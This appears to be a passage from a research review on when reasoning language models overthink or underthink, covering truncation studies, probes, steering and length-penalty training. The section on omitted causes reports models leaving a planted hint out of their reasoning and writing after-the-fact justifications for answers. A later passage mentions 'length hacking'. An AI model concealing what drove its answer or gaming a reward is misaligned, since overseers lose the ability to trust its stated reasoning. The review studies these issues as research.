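### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Some written steps come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, that sentence contributes

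$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest of these jumps was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, so the answer usually settled at one point. That point came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test. In Google's gemma-4-26B, it often came after only 13% to 23%. Both models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work after that point, but their confidence stayed high.

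Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the settling point left the answer the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for changes after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text therefore matters much less, but changing half its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. A real check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged.

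*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss could decode the final answer almost from the start on easier general-knowledge questions, but only later on hard science questions. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty.

However, probes of this kind may detect the words a model is about to write rather than an answer it has settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong candidate answer. A probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97% of the time, but a probe for its final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to detect than the upcoming candidate. Researchers therefore have to test for both explanations when a probe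 succeeds. Cutting off the reasoning avoids this problem because it makes the model answer.

### Directions for reflecting and switching

If overthinking is a poor choice about when to stop, something inside the model should influence that choice. A common way to look for it is to average the model's activity over sentences in which it reflects, and subtract the average over sentences in which it simply calculates. The result is a direction $v$ in the space of possible activity. Researchers can then "steer" the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activity $h$ as it writes:

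$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments of this kind. Calculating, reflecting and moving on to another approach have separate directions in a model's activations, and steering towards calculating reduces overthinking. The direction for backtracking seems to exist already in base models, which fits the evidence that RLVR mainly reinforces what a model can already do.

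The survey also describes probes that can detect from a model's activity whether its current answer is correct. Models often continue reasoning even when the answer is correct. Researchers train these probes using the correct answers, so a probe's success does not establish that the model "knows" it is right and fails to act on it. As with Dalton's carries, the model itself may be unable to use the information that a probe extracts.

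Steering is better evidence about cause. If adding $v$ makes a model reflect more, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, then activity along $v$ can produce reflection. This doesn't show that the model's ordinary reflection arises that way. Finding that reflection stops when the direction is removed would be stronger evidence that it does. The direction may also include things that accompany reflection, such as uncertainty or a tendency to write "wait". Hu and colleagues report that steering works best after the model has finished setting out the problem, and that steering too strongly can bring the original behaviour back. Steering also doesn't explain why training made the model reflect so much.

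### How often the text omits what mattered

Researchers can measure how often a model's written reasoning omits a cause of its answer by planting that cause themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its reasoning in about 75% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 61%. These rates apply to planted hints and to models that are now old, and they would probably be lower where the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training, but still far from reliable.

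A model can also write a plausible derivation of an answer it got some other way. Anthropic reports that when Claude was given a hint on a hard calculation, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice, although the researchers had caused it.

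### What counts as the same strategy

Tracing how Claude adds 36+59 revealed one pathway for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit. It showed neither retrieval, which the answer looks like, nor the carrying that Claude describes in its explanation. The two pathways aren't separate strategies, because they run together and each supplies only part of the answer. The neurons in a bag of heuristics aren't separate strategies for the same reason. Answering immediately and writing out the carrying are two strategies, because the model could do either on the same problem.

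Two procedures can share parts and still be different. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar internal representations of numbers can differ in how those representations function. A better test than shared parts is whether both procedures reach the answer through the same intermediate results, so that changing one of those results has the same effect in both. For example, changing the carry from 1 to 0 in the schoolbook method turns 95 into 85, but the two pathways in Claude's direct answer have no carry to change.

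The two methods should also produce different errors. Forgetting to carry gives 85, while a rough estimate that is too high could give 105. Behaviour can therefore help tell strategies apart when nobody can look inside the solver.

By this test, the solution paths that Zhou and Li counted in Countdown are fairly safe to treat as strategies, because supplying a different first move changed what the model did afterwards. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" are less reliable signs of a change in strategy, since a model can write them long after its answer has stopped changing.

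## Measurements of overthinking and underthinking

To tell whether a late "let me check" is wasted, researchers need some idea of how much reasoning the problem required. Overthinking means spending more than that, at a cost in tokens and sometimes in accuracy. Underthinking means stopping too early, or leaving a promising approach before working it through. Studies measure them in four main ways:

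| Measure | Does it need a known best length? |
|---|---|
| Tokens written after the first correct answer | Yes, it treats the first correct answer as the best place to stop |
| Accuracy of shorter and longer responses | No, it estimates a best length from the responses |
| Number of switches between approaches | No, but it can't show how many switches are too many |
| Accuracy when researchers cut the reasoning short or force it to continue | Only if they compare the full response with the best place to cut |

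Finding the first correct answer requires an answer key. The model doesn't have one, so it may reasonably keep checking an answer that is already right.

### Thirteen solutions to 2+3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached 5 after 39 tokens, then wrote another 862, producing 13 solutions in total. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models did.

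The 13 solutions used seven strategies, some of which children also use. The model stated the addition fact, broke the addition into smaller steps and counted imaginary objects. It also checked the answer by subtraction and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. Nearly half of the solutions repeated an earlier strategy.

Chen and colleagues measure this kind of waste with a score they call outcome efficiency:

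$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{f_i}{t_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $t_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $f_i$ is the number of those tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer anywhere and 0 otherwise. The response to 2+3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%. On three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 42% and 52%.

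The score depends on accuracy as well as waste, because a response with no correct answer counts as zero. An ordinary model that writes one solution and stops therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. Some of the extra solutions were also useful. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time, and in the remaining cases a later solution supplied the correct answer.

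Both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of the MATH500 benchmark and 3.0 on the two hardest. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, so the models adjusted their effort in the right direction, but not by enough.

A model may be able to answer correctly before it writes an answer down. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut correct responses after each step and made the model answer immediately. In four models, 61–93% of the steps came after the first point at which the model could answer correctly. The range fell to 31–60% when GPT-4o mini answered from the same partial texts, so some of the early success came from the original models' own ability rather than from the text they had written.

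### Leaving an approach too soon

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced underthinking as the opposite of overthinking. They used a language model to split responses into "thoughts" wherever the approach changed, often at a word such as "alternatively". On the 2024 AIME competition problems, wrong responses had on average 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between thoughts, so they also switched more often for their length.

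A model might switch a lot because it keeps dropping good ideas, or because it has none. Wang and colleagues therefore asked two other models whether each abandoned thought could have led to the right answer. Their underthinking score covers only the $N$ wrong responses:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{t_i - g_i}{t_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first promising thought, and $t_i$ is again the length of the whole response. A response with no promising thought scores zero. In one response from QwQ, the first thought was sound and took 411 tokens. The model then wrote 7,270 more tokens, which contained 24 further thoughts, and ended with a guess. The response scored 0.946.

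More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that the judges rated correct. The judges' errors weaken this evidence. They had the right answer, yet in a test they accepted 18% of thoughts that had led to a wrong answer. If such errors are independent, a response with ten incorrect thoughts has an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether switching does harm, by making words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's use of switching words fell by more than half, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Early switching seems to have caused some of QwQ's errors, but it probably explains few of DeepSeek-R1's.

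Another way to test an abandoned thought is to make the model finish it. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the model only the question and that thought, and block words such as "wait" and "but" until it reaches an answer. A correct answer is good evidence for the thought only if the model usually fails when it starts from the question alone. They also look for switches that no keyword marks, such as "Let me think about the coordinates", by checking whether the model was very uncertain about its next words on both sides of a paragraph break.

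Under Peng and colleagues' definition, a model can underthink and still answer correctly. If it leaves a sound approach and solves the problem another way, they would call the switch underthinking, while Chen and colleagues might count the extra tokens as overthinking.

Ardiale and Lemaire's measure for children compares switches away from the poorer strategy with switches away from the better one. This would be a better measure for models than the number of switches, because a model that switches constantly may be choosing well if it mostly leaves hopeless approaches.

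### Why long responses are often wrong

Wang and colleagues' 225% compares right and wrong responses to different problems. Hard problems tend to produce long responses and wrong answers, so the two would go together even if length did no harm. In this invented example, longer reasoning raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on both problems:

| | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
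| Easy problem | 80 responses, 85% correct | 20 responses, 95% correct |
| Hard problem | 20 responses, 25% correct | 80 responses, 35% correct |
| Both together | 73% correct | 47% correct |

Long responses look much worse overall because most of them are responses to the hard problem. (Counting looked faster than decomposition in children's free choices for the same reason.)

Difficulty can also distort the inverted-U curves that many studies report, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a length at which accuracy peaked across ten tasks involving logic or tracking a changing state. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found an inverted U in a small model that checks claims against documents, but warns that length isn't the cause, because harder cases produce longer reasoning. The peak may also mean little when a set's problems differ in difficulty.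 *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) points out that AIME has no single best length for this reason.

Comparing responses to the same question removes this problem. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 responses to each question and scored the shortest, the longest and a random one. These are average accuracies on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

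| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain these gaps. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions still needed longer reasoning, so a short response is more likely to be right only when compared with a long response to the same question.

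Even then, a response may be long because the model had already made a mistake. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found the same pattern. Its examples suggest that long responses typically follow an early mistake, such as taking the wrong path, and rarely recover from it. Stopping such a response sooner would save tokens but wouldn't correct the mistake.

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) supports this explanation with 8,230 responses from a model that also works with images. Wrong responses were about as long as correct ones when the model misread the image or lacked a fact, and much longer only when it made an error in reasoning.

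In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for an inverted U between length and accuracy among responses to the same question. They tested three Qwen3 models on school and competition mathematics, and measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to that question. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of the model's correct responses, and lower for shorter and longer responses. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference to accuracy.

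The design may produce part of this result. If a model nearly always or nearly never solves a question, its accuracy on that question can vary little with response length. Correct responses also lie close to their own average length, so if wrong responses vary more in length, they will make up most of the shortest and longest responses, whatever the reason for their length.

### Losing a correct answer

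Researchers can cut a single response at many points instead of comparing different responses. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking Past the Answer* to distinguish two kinds of overthinking. In both, the model could have answered correctly at an earlier cut. In verbose overthinking, the rest of its reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, while in harmful overthinking the model ends up with a wrong answer.

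In five models that reason about images, about 10% of responses showed harmful overthinking. The rates were higher for two models working on text alone. Qwen3 got 58.3% of the 2025 AIME problems right. On another 33.3%, it gave the right answer when its reasoning was cut off at some earlier point, but its final answer was wrong. Stopping at the first point that gave a correct answer would have raised its accuracy to 91.7%, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers.

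Some of those early successes must be luck. Ten independent guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options have a 94% chance of including the right answer, and responses to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, averaged well over 100 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options, where guessing is harder (24% of solved questions, compared with 11% for questions with options). This is a reasonable defence, although the two groups contain different questions, and a model that wavers between a few candidate answers can still reach the right one by chance.

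They also report that after a first correct answer, the probability of still being correct fell to about 20% over the next 100 steps. Only responses that continue for another 100 steps count toward that figure, and those are probably responses to hard questions, so difficulty is confounded with length here too.

Another model sorted 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking from the image tests by type of error. Calculation errors were never the most common type. More often, the model being tested misread the image on a second look or changed its answer without a good reason.

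When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the models as soon as the answer had stayed the same for five steps, responses became about half as long, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Later steps apparently correct some answers and spoil others.

### How large is the loss?

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by collecting 16 answers at every cut. They tested six open models on 963 questions with 16 responses to each. If $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers after step $k$, $k^*$ the earliest step with the highest share, and $n$ the last step, the loss from continuing is

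$$AD = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

On average, accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower at the end than at the best cut, and 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that cut.

This is still an overestimate, because the best cut scores highest partly by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts, so continuing does no harm. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will show about 73% correct on average, an apparent loss of 23 points. Guan and colleagues found in their own checks that the average loss would have been 11.1 points with only 4 answers per cut, so with many more than 16 it would probably be below 9.

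The results also differ between benchmarks:

| | Reasoning tokens after the best cut | Accuracy lost after the best cut |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

The models wasted the most reasoning on MATH500 but lost almost nothing as a result. The large loss on GPQA may be partly due to chance, which has the most influence when a model is unsure.

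On AIME, Guan and colleagues found losses between 1.5 and 9.8 points, whereas Caldarella and colleagues reported 33 points for both of their text models. The models and some of the problems differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how they measured the loss. Caldarella and colleagues count any truncation of the reasoning that gives a correct answer, even if the model was unlikely to give that answer again. Harmful overthinking seems to exist, but the smaller figures are a better estimate of its size.

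Guan and colleagues' token figures are also limited because a model could write up to 4,096 tokens in its answer after each cut, and it may have done some of the missing reasoning there.

The data also allow something like a choice/no-choice comparison, because they include each model's accuracy on every question with no reasoning and with full reasoning. Always reasoning in full gave 72.3% correct. Choosing the better option for each question, with the results already known, gave only about 73%, though it could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 71% of the tokens. For these models, knowing when to skip reasoning would save tokens but correct few answers. Stopping each response at its best cut gave 81%, but that figure includes cuts that gave the right answer by luck.

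### Puzzles with many exact steps

Some tasks require a model to track an exact state through many changes. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that long reasoning fails on these tasks because the chance of an error at each step grows as the reasoning continues. In their main test, models had to rearrange up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

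For GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, they fit an error rate of 2% plus another 0.1% for every step already taken. The table compares this with a constant error rate of 3.5%, chosen here to match the result at depth 30:

| Depth | GPT-4o's accuracy | Constant error rate | Growing error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 70% | 77% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | under 10% beyond this depth | 17% | 10% |

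The growing error rate fits better, but errors accumulate in both cases. Guo and colleagues claim that they accumulate faster as the reasoning gets longer, but call the acceleration modest.

They suggest that the model loses track of the current state because its attention spreads over more and more text. Attention did spread out as reasoning continued, but they estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors.

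Depth is also a property of the puzzle rather than the response. Deeper puzzles need more steps, but the right steps are also harder to find, so difficulty may explain part of the decline. Guo and colleagues write that extended reasoning causes the failures. If length itself were the cause, encouraging models to reason for longer should have lowered accuracy, but when they did this with twelve models, accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point.

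Changing strategy helped much more. The models solved 17% to 42% of puzzles deeper than 20 by reasoning alone, and 76% to 94% when they could use a program that finds the solution. A model that reasons through a deep puzzle when such a program is available makes a selection error, even if every step is correct.

### Do newer models choose better?

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues still described reasoning models as writing too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines the two failures in one score, the harmonic mean of a score $a$ on simple questions, which falls if the model thinks at length, and accuracy $b$ on hard ones:

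$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model has to do well on both the simple and the hard questions to get a high combined score. Without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4% on the simple questions and 32.1% on the hard ones, for a combined score of 48.3%. But a low score on the hard questions doesn't prove underthinking, because the model might fail them however long it reasoned.

Guan and colleagues' measurements show how much some open models adjust their effort. MATH500 is the easier benchmark here and AIME the harder one:

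| Model | Tokens on MATH500 | Tokens on AIME | Ratio | Tokens after the best cut, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 32B | 3,142 | 11,049 | 3.5 | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4,716 | 15,649 | 3.3 | 74.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,400 | 8,210 | 5.9 | 41.1% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b adjusts the length of its reasoning the most and wastes the smallest share of it. But it was less accurate than Qwen3-30B on both benchmarks (93.6% against 96.0% on MATH500 and 75.1% against 85.3% on AIME), so some of Qwen's extra reasoning may have been useful.

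One efficient model doesn't establish a trend, and the newest models in Guan and colleagues' study date from the summer of 2025, so their results can't show whether the leading commercial models of late 2026 are better at choosing how long to reason. Companies often hide these models' full reasoning, which makes it hard to cut a response at chosen points, but effort settings offer another test. Researchers could run every problem at low, medium and high effort, as in the no-choice conditions of the experiments with children, and then let the model decide how long to reason. A model that chooses well should come close to the accuracy of high effort while using far fewer tokens on problems that low effort already solves. To avoid choosing a setting that only looks best by chance, researchers would need to pick the best setting for each problem from one set of responses and score it on another.

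## Training experiments on what causes overthinking and underthinking

To find out why training makes a model reason for too long or stop too soon, researchers have to change part of the training and see how the responses change, because a finished model's responses alone can't show the cause. Researchers have tested four suspected causes: a reward that doesn't account for time, an update formula that penalizes long wrong answers too lightly, habits learned from training data, and poor use of the model's confidence.

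### A reward that ignores time

Under plain RLVR, an extra check that catches one error in a hundred attempts is worth having even if it doubles the length of every response. The obvious experiment is to charge for length. In the simplest version, which He and colleagues used in some of their training runs, the reward is

$$r = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the reasoning and $L_{\max}$ is the longest length allowed. A correct answer that uses half the allowance earns 0.5.

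Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths, keeping the setup otherwise the same. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. Qwen3-4B-Base trained without a penalty answered 19.5% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, and its responses averaged more than 12,000 tokens. With the best penalty, it answered 24.7% correctly using about 6,600 tokens. The 24.7% is the best result from several settings on 30 problems, so it probably overstates the penalty's benefit a little.

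The peak didn't appear everywhere. On the harder 2025 problems, the same model's accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did at least as well on most tests as training with the best penalty. So the lack of a penalty clearly leads to wasted tokens, but it explains wrong answers only in some cases.

Nohara and colleagues also looked at each model's most common answer to a problem over many attempts. This answer was right on more problems as responses got longer, even where single attempts became less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 28 of 64 attempts and scatters the other 36 over a dozen wrong answers. The most common answer would be right, but a single attempt would fail more often than not. Whether long reasoning counts as overthinking can therefore depend on how many attempts the user makes.

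When the reward has no length penalty, training can make responses shorter or longer, depending on what else the reward favours. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened a model's reasoning about audio to almost nothing. With a richer reward based on grading rubrics, but still no length penalty, the responses grew without limit.

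Rewarding good steps can also encourage padding. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong response, so that training can treat the steps before it more leniently than the steps after it. They give the steps before the mistake zero credit rather than positive credit to avoid "length hacking", in which a model would gain by writing more correct steps before going wrong.

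### Dividing by length

The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each response before it averages over responses. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, the gradient for a group of $G$ responses, where response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The factor $1/T_i$ makes each token's share of the advantage smaller in a longer response:

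| Response | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |

The formula favours long wrong responses over short ones, even though the penalties in each wrong response add up to −1. At an early token, the model may start either a short attempt or one ten times as long. If both attempts fail, the token that started the short one is penalised ten times as much, so the model learns to make its wrong responses longer. Among correct responses, the formula favours short ones.

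*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out this bias and proposed a corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, which divides every response by the same constant. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both formulas on competition mathematics. At first, responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong responses were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and it was no less accurate.

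This experiment suggests that the formula caused some of the growth in the length of DeepSeek's R1-Zero responses, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. It can't have caused all of the growth, because responses also grew under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO that they checked, so earlier replications that used PPO hadn't avoided the problem.

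Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Nohara and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the length divisor, from each response's own length to the total number of tokens in the group. With the original rule, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong responses became much longer than its correct ones. A model that had already learned to write long reasoning trained stably under the same rule. Its responses to a given problem varied much less in length (a standard deviation of 45% of the mean, against 110% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base), so dividing by length had less distorting effect.

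Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and wrong responses roughly balance, but that it has more effect in a related method called GSPO.

As a side effect, averaging over all the tokens in a group gives longer responses more weight than the original rule does. If wrong responses are twice as long as correct ones, their weight relative to the correct ones doubles. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this a bias too, although the plain policy gradient has the same property. They compared the two rules on two models and two sets of training problems. Averaging over all tokens reached the higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but the gap was never more than 1.4 percentage points. The choice of rule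 seems to affect length more than accuracy.

### Habits from the training data and setup

Models pick up some of these habits before reinforcement learning starts. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. The base model's responses already included "wait" and "aha", and one included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model, but more reflection wasn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

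Training on worked examples can change the habit quickly. As a comparison for their own method, Peng and colleagues trained models to imitate versions of the models' correct solutions with fewer changes of approach. The responses of a model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank from 4,385 tokens to 2,650 on MATH500, but its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 80.4% there and from 27.5% to 22.9% on AIME. Qwen3-8B's responses became about a third shorter on MATH500, and it lost almost no accuracy on either test. The smaller model seems to have learned to write less without learning when it could do so and still be correct.

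Choosing short examples can also backfire. Nohara and colleagues tested a published method that samples 16 responses to each problem and trains only on the 8 shortest. It was supposed to shorten responses, but responses got longer in both models they tested. The researchers suspect this happened because the method left out long failures, which training would otherwise have discouraged.

In another of their tests, making many updates from each batch of rollouts shortened responses and lowered accuracy. With one update per batch, responses grew longer and accuracy stayed stable.

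A token limit penalizes length only when a response reaches it. The model then gets no reward because it hasn't given an answer. Nohara and colleagues set the limit at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of responses would reach it at the start of training. They used the same limit in all their main runs, so these runs can't show how much a tighter limit would change a model's behavior.

### Staying with a promising approach

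The evidence about confidence is less direct. Probes can detect whether a model's current answer is right, but the model may be unable to use that information. The survey by Hu and colleagues also reports that overthinking often starts when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. When a question lacks a necessary premise, models often identify the gap early but keep reasoning anyway. These are observations of trained models, so they don't show that a better confidence signal would fix the problem.

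Peng and colleagues' SteadyThought comes closer to a test. It trains a model to distinguish approaches worth finishing from those worth abandoning. When the model has abandoned an approach that leads to the right answer, SteadyThought trains it to prefer a completed version of that approach to what it originally wrote after switching.

The table compares SteadyThought with methods that don't train the model. It gives average accuracy and tokens over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark:

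| | R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 55.4%, 6,682 tokens | 80.2%, 6,122 tokens |
| Skip the reasoning | 37.2%, 1,252 | 62.6%, 1,327 |
| Suppress words such as "wait" throughout | 52.5%, 3,845 | 81.1%, 4,762 |
| Discourage switching words early in each approach | 55.9%, 6,591 | 82.0%, 6,046 |
| SteadyThought | 57.3%, 4,680 | 84.2%, 4,011 |

SteadyThought was the most accurate of these methods and saved about a third of the tokens. Peng and colleagues report savings of up to 63.8%, but that figure is for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. Most of Qwen3-8B's accuracy gain came from the programming benchmark, where its score rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. Discouraging switching words instead raised the score to 81.1% while barely changing the number of tokens, so the original score may have been unusually low. On the three mathematics benchmarks, SteadyThought's average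 gain was about 1.5 percentage points.

A model that has learned to persist might also persist with bad approaches. Peng and colleagues tested this by starting models off with a wrong approach. The smaller model recovered and got the right answer 13.2% of the time before SteadyThought training and 20.3% after. Qwen3-8B improved from 23.5% to 26.6%. The training therefore doesn't seem to have made the models more likely to stick with a wrong approach. Both also used about 30% fewer tokens.

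It is still unclear whether the models learned to recognise a promising approach. The preferred continuations were usually much shorter than the rejected ones, so the models may partly have learned to be brief. Training on pairs of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

### When a penalty teaches a model to give up

A length penalty can do the most harm on problems that a model can't yet solve. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a hard problem and all of them are wrong. Without a penalty, the model would learn nothing from this group. With the simple penalty above and a limit of 16,000 tokens, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages:

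| Length of wrong response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.0625 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.1250 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 tokens | −0.1875 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 tokens | −0.2500 | −1.34 |

When a group has no correct answer, a length penalty strongly encourages the model to fail quickly. A weaker penalty wouldn't help, because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks with it and the advantages stay the same. Developers can avoid this by discarding these groups or by applying the penalty only to correct answers.

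*CODA* (2026) points out that a uniform penalty may also suit easy problems better than hard ones. Several methods therefore adjust the penalty for difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the share of attempts that succeed. If the exponent is 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves on 2 of 16 attempts gets an eighth of the full penalty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) goes further and rewards longer responses on hard problems, because it found that models write less on the hardest problems than on somewhat easier ones.

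*The Halt Vector* (2026) shows why adjustment seems necessary, and also how little it may achieve. In a sample of 3,000 problems, correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A single length budget left about half the problems without a useful training signal. But when the researchers trained models and tested them on problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, the adjusted budgets had no clear advantage:

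| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.3% | 6,280 |
| Same penalty for every problem | 80.3% | 5,911 |
| Budget for each problem, best version | 83.0% | 5,996 |
| Budget for each problem, all the data | 79.2% | 6,264 |

The uniform penalty saved the most tokens, but only 6%. The two versions with separate budgets differed more from each other in accuracy than either did from the uniform penalty, so the accuracy differences may be mostly noise.

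### Choosing whether to think at all

Some training methods let a model skip written reasoning altogether. The common failure is that the model ends up always thinking or never thinking. This can happen just because the price of thinking is wrong. Suppose thinking raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy problems and from 20% to 60% on hard ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the average rewards are:

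| Price of thinking | Easy: think / answer directly | Hard: think / answer directly | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.20 | Always think |
| 0.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.20 | Think on hard problems |
| 0.5 | 0.45 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Never think |

Choosing between thinking and answering directly is worthwhile only when the penalty for thinking is between 0.05 and 0.40. Even then, the model must be able to tell easy problems from hard ones and must try both options often enough to learn from them. A model that almost always thinks produces few direct answers for training to reinforce, just as a rarely used solution path gets little reinforcement under RLVR.

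Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, worked on this problem at the payment company PayPal. They trained Qwen3-8B to choose the right software tool for requests in a simulated online shop, such as looking up an order. Their reward for a response to request $x$ is

$$r = y - \alpha\, s(x)\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences of reasoning and $s(x)$ is the share of sampled attempts that succeed. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, twenty sentences cost 0.18 points on a request that the model gets right 90% of the time and 0.02 on one that it gets right 10% of the time.

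In one version of the method, Ge and colleagues sample equal numbers of responses with thinking switched on and off, much like the no-choice conditions in the experiments with children. They then form pairs of responses and keep a pair with probability

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

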